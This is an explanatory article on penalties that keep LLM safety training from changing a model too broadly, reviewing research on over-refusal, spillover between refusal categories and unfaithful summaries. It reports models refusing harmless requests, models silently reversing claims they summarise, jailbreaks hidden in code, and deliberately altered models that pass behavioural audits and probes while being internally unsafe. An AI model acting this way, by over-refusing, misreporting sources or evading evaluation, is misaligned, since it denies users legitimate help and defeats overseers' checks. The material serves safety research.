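# Faithfulness penalties in safety training: keeping changes to a model's internals narrow

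## What a faithfulness penalty is

A faithfulness penalty is an extra term in the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model to behave more safely. It raises the loss when training changes the model's behaviour or internal workings beyond what the developers intended. Developers add it because a model can pass a safety test for the wrong reason.

Suppose a model answers questions about making chemical weapons, and its developer wants it to refuse. The developer collects several hundred such questions, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. In testing, the model refuses every weapons question that was left out of training and still answers a control set of questions about cooking, history and tax. Then a teacher asks it to balance the equation for making ammonia, and it refuses that too. The model has learned to refuse questions that contain chemical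 vocabulary. This rule gave the same test results as the intended one because every weapons question contained chemical words and no control question did. Users notice the over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, but the model may also still answer a weapons question phrased in everyday words.

Safety training is any further training intended to make a language model's behaviour safer. In this case, the intended change is refusal of weapons questions, along with the internal changes that ought to produce it. Any other change is off-target. The rule keyed to chemical words is an over-broad mechanism because it produces the wanted behaviour but also acts on inputs it should leave alone.

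### What there is inside a model to change

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own vector of numbers, often thousands of numbers long, and this vector is the activation. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

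$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer ℓ, and $h'_\ell$ is the activation after attention has added its output. Each part of a layer adds to a running total, the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. This makes narrow changes hard, because whatever training adds at an early layer goes into the total, where it can affect every later layer.

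A single entry in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers describe changes using directions, which are lines in activation space that go with a trait or concept. A common way to find a refusal direction is to run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first. A new activation's position along this direction roughly indicates how strongly refusal is present, and adding a multiple of the direction during use pushes the model towards refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents it. A penalty tied to that one direction would miss any others.

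Sparse autoencoders offer a finer breakdown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained on the activations of a frozen model. It expands an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $a$ in which few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds $x$ from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, put the usual expansion at 16 to 128 times the original length and give the training objective as

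$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The first part is the rebuilding error, and the second keeps most entries near zero. Each entry corresponds to a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as organic solvents or a request for instructions. A trainer could in principle use such features to see that the refusals in the example depend on the solvents and hardly at all on the request. But the rebuilding is never perfect, and a change in the part it misses does not show up in any feature.

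Training changes activations indirectly, by adjusting the weights, the stored numbers with which each layer computes. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, in many small steps that each lower the loss a little. To save memory, developers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original weight matrices and learn a correction to each, built as the product of two thin matrices. An adapter has few numbers to train, but its effect can still be broad because the correction acts on every input that passes through the layer, including chemistry homework questions. Keeping the weights close to their original values does not guarantee a narrow effect either. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that fine-tuning on a single corrected example tends to overfit even under such a constraint.

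### The general objective

Safety training with a faithfulness penalty minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \lambda \, P(\theta, \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where θ stands for the weights in training. The safety loss is high while the model complies with harmful requests and falls as it learns to refuse them. It takes the same value whichever mechanism produces the refusals. The penalty $P$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, a frozen copy from before training with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The trainer usually computes it on a retain set, examples on which the trained model should behave, or compute, as the reference model does. The penalty weight λ fixes how much a unit of off-target change counts against a unit of safety loss.

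Many penalties compare the two models' next-token predictions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

The first token of the reply to the teacher's question about ammonia can be simplified to two options, one that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training shifts these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If training reverses them, to 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 1.76, and if nothing changes it is zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two models in the formula changes the divergence for the shift to even odds from 0.37 to 0.51.

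Suppose the retain set includes harmless chemistry questions. A model that refuses based on vocabulary and a model that recognises requests for a weapon both have a low safety loss. The first has a large penalty on every one of those questions, while the second has almost none and therefore a lower total loss. Training begins with θ equal to $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, where the usual penalties and their gradients are zero, so they affect training only after the safety loss has changed the model. At λ = 0 the procedure is ordinary safety training. At a very large λ the model can hardly change in any way that the penalty registers, and if the intended change is one of these, the model does not learn to refuse.

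The penalty can also compare whole activations, chosen directions or SAE features, or the weights themselves, instead of predictions. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues write the general training objective as a target objective plus λ times a preservation objective, which compares the new model with the base model. They add a mask that specifies which weights may change at all. A trainer may use the mask together with the penalty, which restricts the effect of the changes. They also warn that an update confined to the wrong components may fail to produce the behaviour, or may shift it to other parts of the model.

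### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

The word already has two established uses in research on language models, and both lie close enough to this one to cause confusion.

In work on reasoning models, faithfulness is a property of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The chain is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how little this has to do with good behaviour as such. Its experiments trained models on mathematics problems and then, at test time, planted hints with wrong values in the questions. Models trained for faithfulness followed the wrong hints about as often as models trained in the ordinary way. The difference was that the influence of the hint stayed visible in the written reasoning, where a human or an automated monitor could catch it. *LIFT* (2025) even has a training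 loss named "faithfulness" with a KL term next to it, an objective that looks on paper much like a faithfulness penalty, but it too concerns whether answers depend on the written steps. (A further sense, faithfulness to the task a model has been given, turns up in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which argues that alignment training can cause models to override it silently.)

In interpretability, the study of model internals, faithfulness is a property of a simplified stand-in for a model. In the weaker sense, a stand-in is faithful if its outputs match the model's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses this sense. It selects a small set of a model's components, and its "faithfulness loss" is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those that remain after an intervention based on that selection. In the stronger sense, which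 Olah (2025) uses in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the stand-in should also reach those outputs in the same way. A stand-in can match a model's outputs through a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, and it may then behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah's demonstration uses a one-layer network that computes absolute values, with two units for each input dimension: $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder, which is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, stands in for the original. On varied data, the transcoder recovers the same units. Olah then made one particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed an extra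 feature, absent from the original network, that fires on that input and produces the whole answer. Training favours this shortcut because it rewards sparse activity, and one memorised feature is sparser than three general ones.

Olah's remedy was to add a penalty on the difference between the two networks' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. On the repeated input, the memorised feature makes each output depend on inputs that should be irrelevant to it, so the new term penalises the shortcut even though the outputs are correct. With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, but the features for the three dimensions involved were slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder could in principle get around the penalty by manipulating its gradients, and that a perfect match may not even be desirable in real networks. He asks readers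 to treat the note as preliminary, low-confidence thoughts shared at a lab meeting. His one clear example is enough to show that the problem exists, but it remains open whether the penalty works outside a toy model.

Safety training is faithful when the safety gain comes from the intended internal change. Olah's question of whether the right behaviour comes from the right mechanism applies here too, but his standard of comparison applies only in part. A transcoder has an original to copy. In safety training, the reference model is the standard for everything that should stay the same, but no model already contains the intended change, so the trainer has to specify it some other way.

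### Locality, the weaker property

Most penalties measure locality, meaning that little changes besides the target. A faithful change must be local, but a local change can still rely on the wrong mechanism. For example, the model in the opening example could have memorised the exact wording of the several hundred training questions and refused only those. Its chemistry lessons would be unaffected and a penalty on the retain set would stay near zero, but a user could still get the weapons instructions by simply rephrasing a question.

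A less artificial case comes from earlier studies cited by Barez and colleagues, which found that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back. Whether a wrapper counts as faithful depends on what the trainer intended. It may be exactly the intended change if the aim was a habit of refusing. But if the aim was to remove the knowledge, the wrapper is local and wrong, and no penalty on unrelated inputs will reveal this. Despite its name, a faithfulness penalty on its own only discourages off-target change, and someone still has to check that the remaining change is the intended one.

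The idea of locality comes from model editing, which tries to correct single errors in a trained network without retraining it. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) required an edit to be reliable, local and efficient, and added a locality term to the loss, a weighted KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit. They tested this on a small image classifier by editing it to assign single test images to randomly chosen classes, then measuring how much each edit shifted the error rate over the whole test set. For a normally trained classifier, the best of their simple editing methods caused an average shift of 1.77 percentage points. Training with a locality weight of 0.01 reduced this to 0.86 points and left the classifier's own error rate almost unchanged at 6.31%. A weight of 0.1 reduced the shift further, to 0.65 points, but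 raised the error rate to 7.19%, the same trade-off that λ governs.

Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to language models. In their example, a model names Theresa May as British prime minister and should now name Boris Johnson. The edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer when asked who the prime minister is, and local if its answer to an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for, does not change. They also required generality, meaning the model should give the new answer to rephrased questions such as "Who is the UK PM?" The memorising model described above would fail this requirement. In their experiments, fine-tuning on the correction while continuing to train on the original data improved locality, but the correction did not carry over to rephrased questions. All three requirements test only behaviour, so an edit can meet them and still work by an unintended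 route.

Later editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate the layers that store a fact and alter only the weights there. Limiting where the weights change did not by itself keep the effects small. Barez and colleagues report that these methods still caused substantial side effects on general abilities, though newer methods have largely reduced those side effects.

Safety training uses the locality term from model editing, but random inputs are less suitable for computing it. Mitchell and colleagues drew their unrelated inputs at random, which is reasonable when the edit concerns one fact about one office-holder, because a random question almost never touches that fact. In safety training, a random sample of ordinary requests would also contain little chemistry, so a penalty computed on it would hardly reflect the fault in the opening example. The inputs that matter are the ones closest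 to the intended change, and somebody has to decide which of them the change should affect.

### Two uses of the same penalty

An objective of the same form can also protect a model's safety while it is trained for something else. Training a model in reasoning or in a customer's line of business may make it less safe, so a developer can add a penalty to help preserve its existing safety.

| | Penalty during safety training | Penalty during other training |
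|---|---|---|
| The main loss teaches | refusals or other safe behaviour | reasoning, a task, new knowledge |
| The penalty protects | everything outside the intended change | the safety the model already has |
| Typical retain set | harmless requests, general text | harmful requests, other alignment data |
| Failure it guards against | an over-broad mechanism | erosion of safety |

Most published experiments belong in the right-hand column. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalises movement along a safety direction while a model learns to reason, but does not directly penalise movement at right angles to it. A penalty for safety training would need to do roughly the opposite, allowing movement along the safety direction and restricting the rest. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) keeps the model's raw scores for a chosen list of safety-related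 tokens close to those of the base model. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) penalises departure from a reference model and adjusts the penalty's strength to the estimated risk. It reports fewer successful attacks than after standard fine-tuning, with task performance preserved. In *Selective Generalization*, a forum post on capability training that risks making a model misaligned, a plain KL penalty on alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, though the trade-off between capability and alignment persisted.

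These results are good evidence that a penalty can hold a chosen property near its starting value while training changes other things, but they are weaker evidence about safety training. A model's existing refusals are a fairly compact target, and a developer can test them with a list of harmful prompts. A penalty of the kind in the left-hand column has to protect everything else the model does, which no list covers. Some of that behaviour can also be closely related to what the training must change. For example, a model must recognise chemical vocabulary to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and the training has to leave its other uses of that vocabulary alone.

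Penalties of this kind have no standard name, and "faithfulness penalty" is more a description than an established term. Researchers working on model editing use the term "locality loss", and Zhang and colleagues use "preservation objective". Methods that protect safety are mostly called regularisation or named after what they hold fixed. A search for "faithfulness loss" mainly finds work on chains of thought and on circuits. The names also do not show which of the two uses a method serves. To determine that, one has to check which data go into the main loss and which go into the penalty.

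## Recognising a safety gain that rests on an over-broad change

The model that refused the chemistry teacher passed its tests because the control set contained no harmless chemistry questions. Researchers have found over-broad changes by testing models on harmless requests written to resemble the harmful training examples, and by altering a model's activations to see which behaviours change together. Most of their experiments involve safety training without a faithfulness penalty, so they show what a penalty would have to prevent but don't test whether it can.

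### Harmless words that come to trigger refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced over-refusal to the wording of the harmful training examples. In one example, a user wants help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The harm lies in the deception, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and mentions ordinary activities, such as creating a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, and nothing in the loss marks the deceptive part as the reason. The paper uses the term "refusal trigger" for what remains of a harmful example after the openly harmful cues are removed.

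To extract the triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training query to keep only its harmless content, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. A question about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also produced three looser versions of each trigger. The closest was a paraphrase, the next could drop one element, and the loosest kept little more than the general topic (in this example, how to obtain documents safely from an office).

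They then safety-trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had already been removed. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on harmful queries alone, it refused all of the triggers and 96.4% of the loosest versions. When benign examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4% of the triggers but only 45.4% of the loosest versions. The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training examples, as one would expect if it had learned to respond to what surrounded the harm as well as to the harm itself.

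The activations fit this account. The everyday questions that a safety-trained Llama 2 model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This is only a correlation, but the rephrasing test, which varies the wording directly, supports the same account.

Developers usually try to prevent over-refusal by adding harmless requests with normal answers to the training data, often from a general dataset such as Alpaca. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 benign examples they built from the triggers. The figures below are for Llama 3. Attack success is the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

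| | Before training | About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused (%)* | | | |
| Koala (everyday chat) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| *Attack success (%)* | | | |
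| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The Alpaca model refuses nearly every harmful request, but it also refuses nearly every school mathematics problem. A developer who looked only at the bottom three rows would miss this fault and prefer the Alpaca model. Using the matched set, which is about a ninetieth of the size, almost removes the fault but lets a few more harmful requests through.

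Matched data reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusal of harmless requests below the starting level, but their figures show this on only two benchmarks, both with other training methods. In the comparison above, all five refusal rates stay higher than before training. The highest are on OR-Bench's hard subset and the harmless half of JailbreakBench, which consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The scoring is also crude, since it searches for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts an evasive answer without such a phrase as help.

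A further comparison suggests that the 248 examples are effective because they are close to the harmful ones. When the researchers built the benign set from looser rephrasings of the triggers, refusals of ordinary requests in Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the loosest rephrasings they reached 60.3%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. The broader refusal rule lowered attack success on SORRY-Bench only from about 8% to about 4%.

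One of the training methods was reinforcement learning with an objective that already included a KL penalty against a reference model, but the penalty alone did not prevent over-refusal. With Alpaca as the benign data, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 16.8% to 98.5%, compared with 57.1% when the matched set was used.

### Behaviours that move together

Triggers make a change affect more inputs, but a change can also affect more behaviours, because a model may use the same part of activation space for several of them. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave generally, is the extreme case. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) looked for this sharing in six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*.

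Their main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories that models tend to refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. The researchers gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other. The two directions along which these differences vary most define a plane for each category, the "low-rank subspace" of the title. They then removed each category's plane from the activations and measured the change in the decision margin, the log-probability of the label REFUSE minus that of COMPLY, for all five categories.

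In Llama 3 8B, removing a category's plane shifted that category's own margin by 4.06 on average and the other categories' margins by 3.71. The corresponding shifts were 5.03 and 4.73 in Gemma 2 9B, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral 7B. If the two labels were the only options, a shift of 3.71 could take a model from a 90% chance of refusing to 18%. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the spread to other categories is not simply the result of deleting any two directions.

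The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected the margins for sexual and harmful requests, but removing either of their planes had little effect on the margin for deceptive requests. A developer who tested for side effects in only one direction could miss most of them.

Using fewer directions made the intervention more selective but weaker. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, removing one direction per category shifted that category's margin by 2.1 and the other categories' margins by 1.2. With two directions, the shifts were 4.3 and 3.8. With three, they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the side effects were larger than the intended effect.

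Sharma and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how closely a category's plane aligns with the directions that carry the decision to refuse or comply. They argue that overlap between two planes makes side effects possible, and that alignment with the decision directions determines how strong those effects are. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Overlap correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, but Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. In the paper's appendix, stronger side effects are associated with weaker alignment for several of the larger models, the reverse of the main result.

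The headline numbers should also be read with care because the five "behaviours" are all kinds of refusal, and the planes that the researchers removed still included the general decision to refuse or comply. Much of the effect on other categories may come from deleting that shared decision. After taking it out, the team still found directions shared by pairs of categories, and removing these changed refusal in both, so the categories share more than the general decision. All of these results come from deletions in a finished model, so they make spillover during safety training plausible but don't measure it.

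Developers sometimes hope that improving one behaviour will also improve another. For example, a model that is less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to please or flatter a user at the expense of independent judgement, might also refuse harmful requests more readily. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B).

The researchers first found the SAE feature that best separated sycophantic from independent answers to the same request. Then they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, adding the feature's direction to the activations throughout training. Since the direction already supplied some of the sycophancy, the weights had less of it to learn. After training, they removed the direction and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The set-up limits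 how much of an unwanted trait a model picks up, and its loss has no term for change elsewhere, so it belongs to neither use of a penalty.

Sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points in the 2B model and 53.5 in the 35B model. But on 296 plainly harmful requests, the 2B model's refusal rate fell by 7.1 points, and the 9B model's rate also fell slightly at a stronger setting. Only the 35B model's rate rose, by 1.7 points, or about five requests. The feature did not reliably control refusal, even though harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of conflict the researchers used to choose it.

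In control experiments, injecting directions from randomly chosen SAE features increased refusal as much as the chosen feature did, or more. In the 35B model, strong random injections also matched or exceeded the chosen feature's reduction in sycophancy. A trainer who had tested only the chosen feature would have credited the improvement to the wrong cause. At small doses, however, reversing the sign of the chosen feature reversed the effect on sycophancy more clearly than reversing the sign of the random ones did.

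The two behaviours were partly linked. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence of praise, trust or disappointment to urge the model to comply, ordinary sycophancy training lowered refusal by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B. Selected models trained with the feature regained 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points. They describe some of these training settings as exploratory, so the exact sizes may not hold up. Still, the link appeared under social pressure and barely showed in plain requests, so testing only one kind of request would have been misleading, whichever kind it was.

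### Summaries that change the source

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* documents a side effect of post-training that users may never notice, whereas they can see an unwanted refusal. In its experiments, models summarised 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally hold to be true in one and contradicted it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The FaithGap is the rate of faithful summaries for the agreeing documents minus the rate for the contradicting ones.

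The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model with the open Tulu 3 recipe, once with its safety examples and once without them, to test the role of safety data. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning and continues with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score after supervised fine-tuning | 88.2 | 49.6 |
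| Safety score after DPO | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Capability score after supervised fine-tuning | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| Capability score after DPO | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning (points) | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| FaithGap after DPO (points) | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Without the safety data, the models were much less safe but slightly more faithful to the documents. The overall gain was small because faithfulness rose on documents about safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, but fell slightly on factual and mathematical claims. The rise on safety topics was 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 after DPO.

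Safety data make models less willing to report claims of the kind they cover, but more than nine-tenths of the final FaithGap remained in the model trained without them. Capability scores also fell, which shows that the removed examples taught more than safety. The two models therefore differ in other ways too, which limits what we can conclude from comparing them.

The form of the failure matters more for detection than its average size. In the released Tulu 3 70B models, the version before DPO summarised 90.9% of the contradicting safety documents faithfully. After DPO the rate was 36.3%, and 46.9% of summaries reversed the claim without any notice. Refusal benchmarks do not test for this, and the usual summarisation benchmarks use uncontroversial sources. If the intended change was to stop the model spreading misinformation in its own voice, the training also affected a task in which the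 model was only meant to report someone else's words.

Two follow-up experiments give some idea of the mechanism. When the researchers rebuilt the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred answers, the FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. As with the matched benign data, the remedy was to train on the neighbouring case with the right answer. In Gemma 3 27B, a single direction accounted for most of the difference between the activations for the two kinds of document. Removing that direction restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 failed cases, though the sample is very small.

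### Models that match their base until something disturbs them

Better test inputs would have exposed each of these faults, but Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models whose fault did not show in any of their ordinary tests. For each of three small safety-trained models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, they trained a version that kept refusing as its base did, while its middle-layer activations came to resemble those of an openly harmful copy. To keep the outputs close to the base model's, they used a KL penalty against it, among other loss terms.

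They then audited each pair without interfering with the models. On direct harmful requests, the altered models were at least as safe as their bases. The share of harmless requests answered and the over-refusal rate changed by at most four percentage points. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round refusals, worked better on one altered model and worse on another, so they did not consistently distinguish altered models from their bases. The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell the base model's refusals from its harmful answers. The probe separated the altered model's answers just as cleanly, so it did not reveal the change either.

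The auditors found the altered models easier to push into harmful behaviour than their bases. Small changes to the activations, chosen to elicit harmful answers, succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts in the altered models and on 3% to 48% in the bases. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12%. When briefly trained further on harmful data, the altered models complied at a high rate within five steps, while the bases took 10 to 25. An unaltered model can be fragile too, as the 48% shows, so the useful comparison is between a model and its own base.

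Jiang and colleagues made these models on purpose. Their result shows that such models can exist, but they do not claim that ordinary training produces them. A KL term on outputs helped to make the altered models look unchanged, so low divergence from a reference model on ordinary prompts cannot rule out a large internal change. The probe's failure shows that reading activations can also miss such a change when the probe tracks only the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer.

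### Evidence that safety training changes little

Older work is more reassuring. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, concluded that safety fine-tuning minimally changes the MLP weights and that the change acts mainly on unsafe inputs. Most of their experiments used very small models and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to apply it to, and only the combination determined whether the input was safe. In their English analogy, "design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. They trained the models to give an empty answer to unsafe inputs and to carry out safe ones as usual, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning (which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer).

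They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and examined the difference, $\Delta W$. A few directions accounted for most of its effect. Activations from unsafe inputs lay along these directions much more than activations from safe inputs, on which $\Delta W$ had almost no effect. As the researchers gradually added $\Delta W$ back, refusal of unsafe inputs strengthened and performance on safe inputs held steady. Adding more than the full amount made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks. They found similar patterns when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions, although those versions differ from the base models by more than safety training.

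This is the best evidence against the idea that safety training is bound to be over-broad, but the result may depend on the training data. In the artificial language, many of the same tasks and materials occurred in both safe and unsafe inputs, and the models trained on both. In effect, every unsafe example had matched benign data, which Xue and colleagues' Alpaca runs lacked. On this reading, the two studies are consistent, and training produced a narrow change where the data ruled out the broad one.

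Even in this favourable case, training had some effect on safe inputs. The model's output became more sensitive to small changes in them and less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs. $\Delta W$ was also too narrow to stop one type of jailbreak, which succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO. The jailbreak produced activations that looked like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly acted on them.

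### Why a small weight change can act broadly

The size of a weight change and the breadth of its effect are different quantities. A change to one weight matrix acts on an incoming activation $a$ as

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i^\top a)\, u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that the change responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it writes to in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response. The usual measure of the size of $\Delta W$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, depends only on these strengths. The breadth of the change depends on how many inputs have activations with a component along some $v_i$.

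By this measure, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns that preserves the length of every activation has size 64. A change with a single direction and a strength of 1 has size 1, about 1.6% of that. But for an activation that points along $v$, the change adds an output as long as the layer's original output. The added output is half as long for an activation whose cosine with $v$ is 0.5, and zero for one at right angles to $v$.

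The change affects few inputs if $v$ picks out requests for weapons, but it affects every chemistry lesson if $v$ picks out chemical vocabulary. $\Delta W$ has exactly the same size and the same number of directions in both cases, so no measurement of the weights alone can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires running inputs through the model, including chemistry questions, whether the test measures internal changes or behaviour.

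The effect can grow after the layer. Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W$ wrote mostly to directions that the original matrix could hardly produce, so later layers can respond to its output as a distinct new signal. The choice between answering and refusing is also close to a threshold. In the two-option example of the teacher's question, a shift of 2.2 in the log-odds turns a 90% chance of an answer into an even chance. A reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

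### Warning signs

- Refusals of harmless requests become more frequent as the wording gets closer to the harmful training examples, even if the overall rate on everyday chat looks acceptable.
- All the benign training data come from a general dataset, and nobody has written harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts.
- Training against one category of harm moves refusal rates in others, or moves them in one direction only.
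- A random direction or feature of the same strength produces about the same safety gain as the chosen one.
- The model softens, omits or reverses sensitive claims when its task is to summarise or extract them.
- The model matches its reference on ordinary prompts but gives way to a smaller disturbance, or after fewer steps of further training.
- The case for a narrow change rests on a small distance between the old and new weights, or on low KL divergence over general text.

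## Specifying what should change and what should stay

A trainer can penalize off-target changes only after deciding which changes are on target. For the weapons questions, the trainer has to choose the behaviour to change, the inputs on which it should change, and the retain set. If the penalty applies to the model's internals, the trainer also has to list the directions or features that are meant to change.

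### The behaviour and the inputs

"Refuse questions about chemical weapons" is too broad a description. It covers a history student who asks about the ban on poison gas and a nurse who asks how to treat exposure. A better description specifies what a reply must not provide, such as practical help with making, obtaining or using a weapon. It must also specify whether the model should only decline or should lose the knowledge.

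The inputs need a separate description because a model can refuse a plain request and answer the same request in disguise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, using safety training without a faithfulness penalty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary refusals with LoFiT, a method that learns small additions to the outputs of chosen attention heads. After training, plain harmful requests succeeded 2.5% of the time, but six types of jailbreak succeeded 44.9% of the time on average. Hiding the request in code for the model to complete succeeded 77.0% of the time. If the intended change covers such disguises, the target inputs should include requests in everyday words, inside a story and inside code, with some disguises held back for testing.

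### The retain set

The retain set can only be a sample of everything that should stay the same. The most valuable examples are near misses, harmless requests that share wording or subject matter with the target inputs. The set should also include ordinary unrelated requests, because training can damage abilities unrelated to the target topic. It should include other kinds of harmful requests that the reference model already refuses, because training against one category can shift refusals in another.

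Many general examples do not make up for a lack of near misses. Yang and colleagues mixed 60,000 helpful instructions with 10,000 harmful ones, yet their conventionally trained Qwen 2.5 7B refused 32.8% of 250 harmless but unsafe-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark. This agrees with the earlier result for benign examples matched to refusal triggers, although both results concern the main training data and not a penalty.

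Near misses are also the hardest examples to label. If a harmful request ends up in the retain set by mistake, the safety loss pushes the model to refuse similar requests while the penalty pushes it to keep answering them. Leaving out any prompt on which reviewers disagree is safer. The trainer should also check how the reference model behaves on each retained prompt, because the penalty preserves that model's mistakes along with its good answers. If the reference model already refuses the ammonia question, the correct answer belongs in the main training data.

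### Finding candidate directions and features

A penalty on outputs requires only these sets of inputs. A penalty on only some internal changes also requires candidates for the changes to allow. The simplest way to find them is to subtract the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on a contrasting set.

The direction that a trainer gets by subtracting averages depends heavily on which questions serve as the contrast. Suppose that activations have one direction for chemistry and another, at right angles to it, for wanting a weapon. Weapons questions score 1 on both, and cooking questions score 0 on both. The difference between their averages points halfway between the two directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, so using it as the target would permit the over-broad change the penalty was meant to prevent. Harmless chemistry questions score 1 for chemistry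 and 0 for wanting a weapon, so using them as the contrast cancels the chemistry part and leaves only the direction for wanting a weapon.

A trainer can quickly check what a direction contains by finding the tokens closest to it. *JBShield* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, does this after subtracting the activations of paired harmful and benign prompts and extracting the main direction of the differences. Directions for harmful content often match tokens such as "toxic" and "danger", while those for jailbreaks match "sure" and "yes". If the tokens closest to a supposed weapons direction were names of solvents, the trainer would have reason to look for prompts that give a better contrast.

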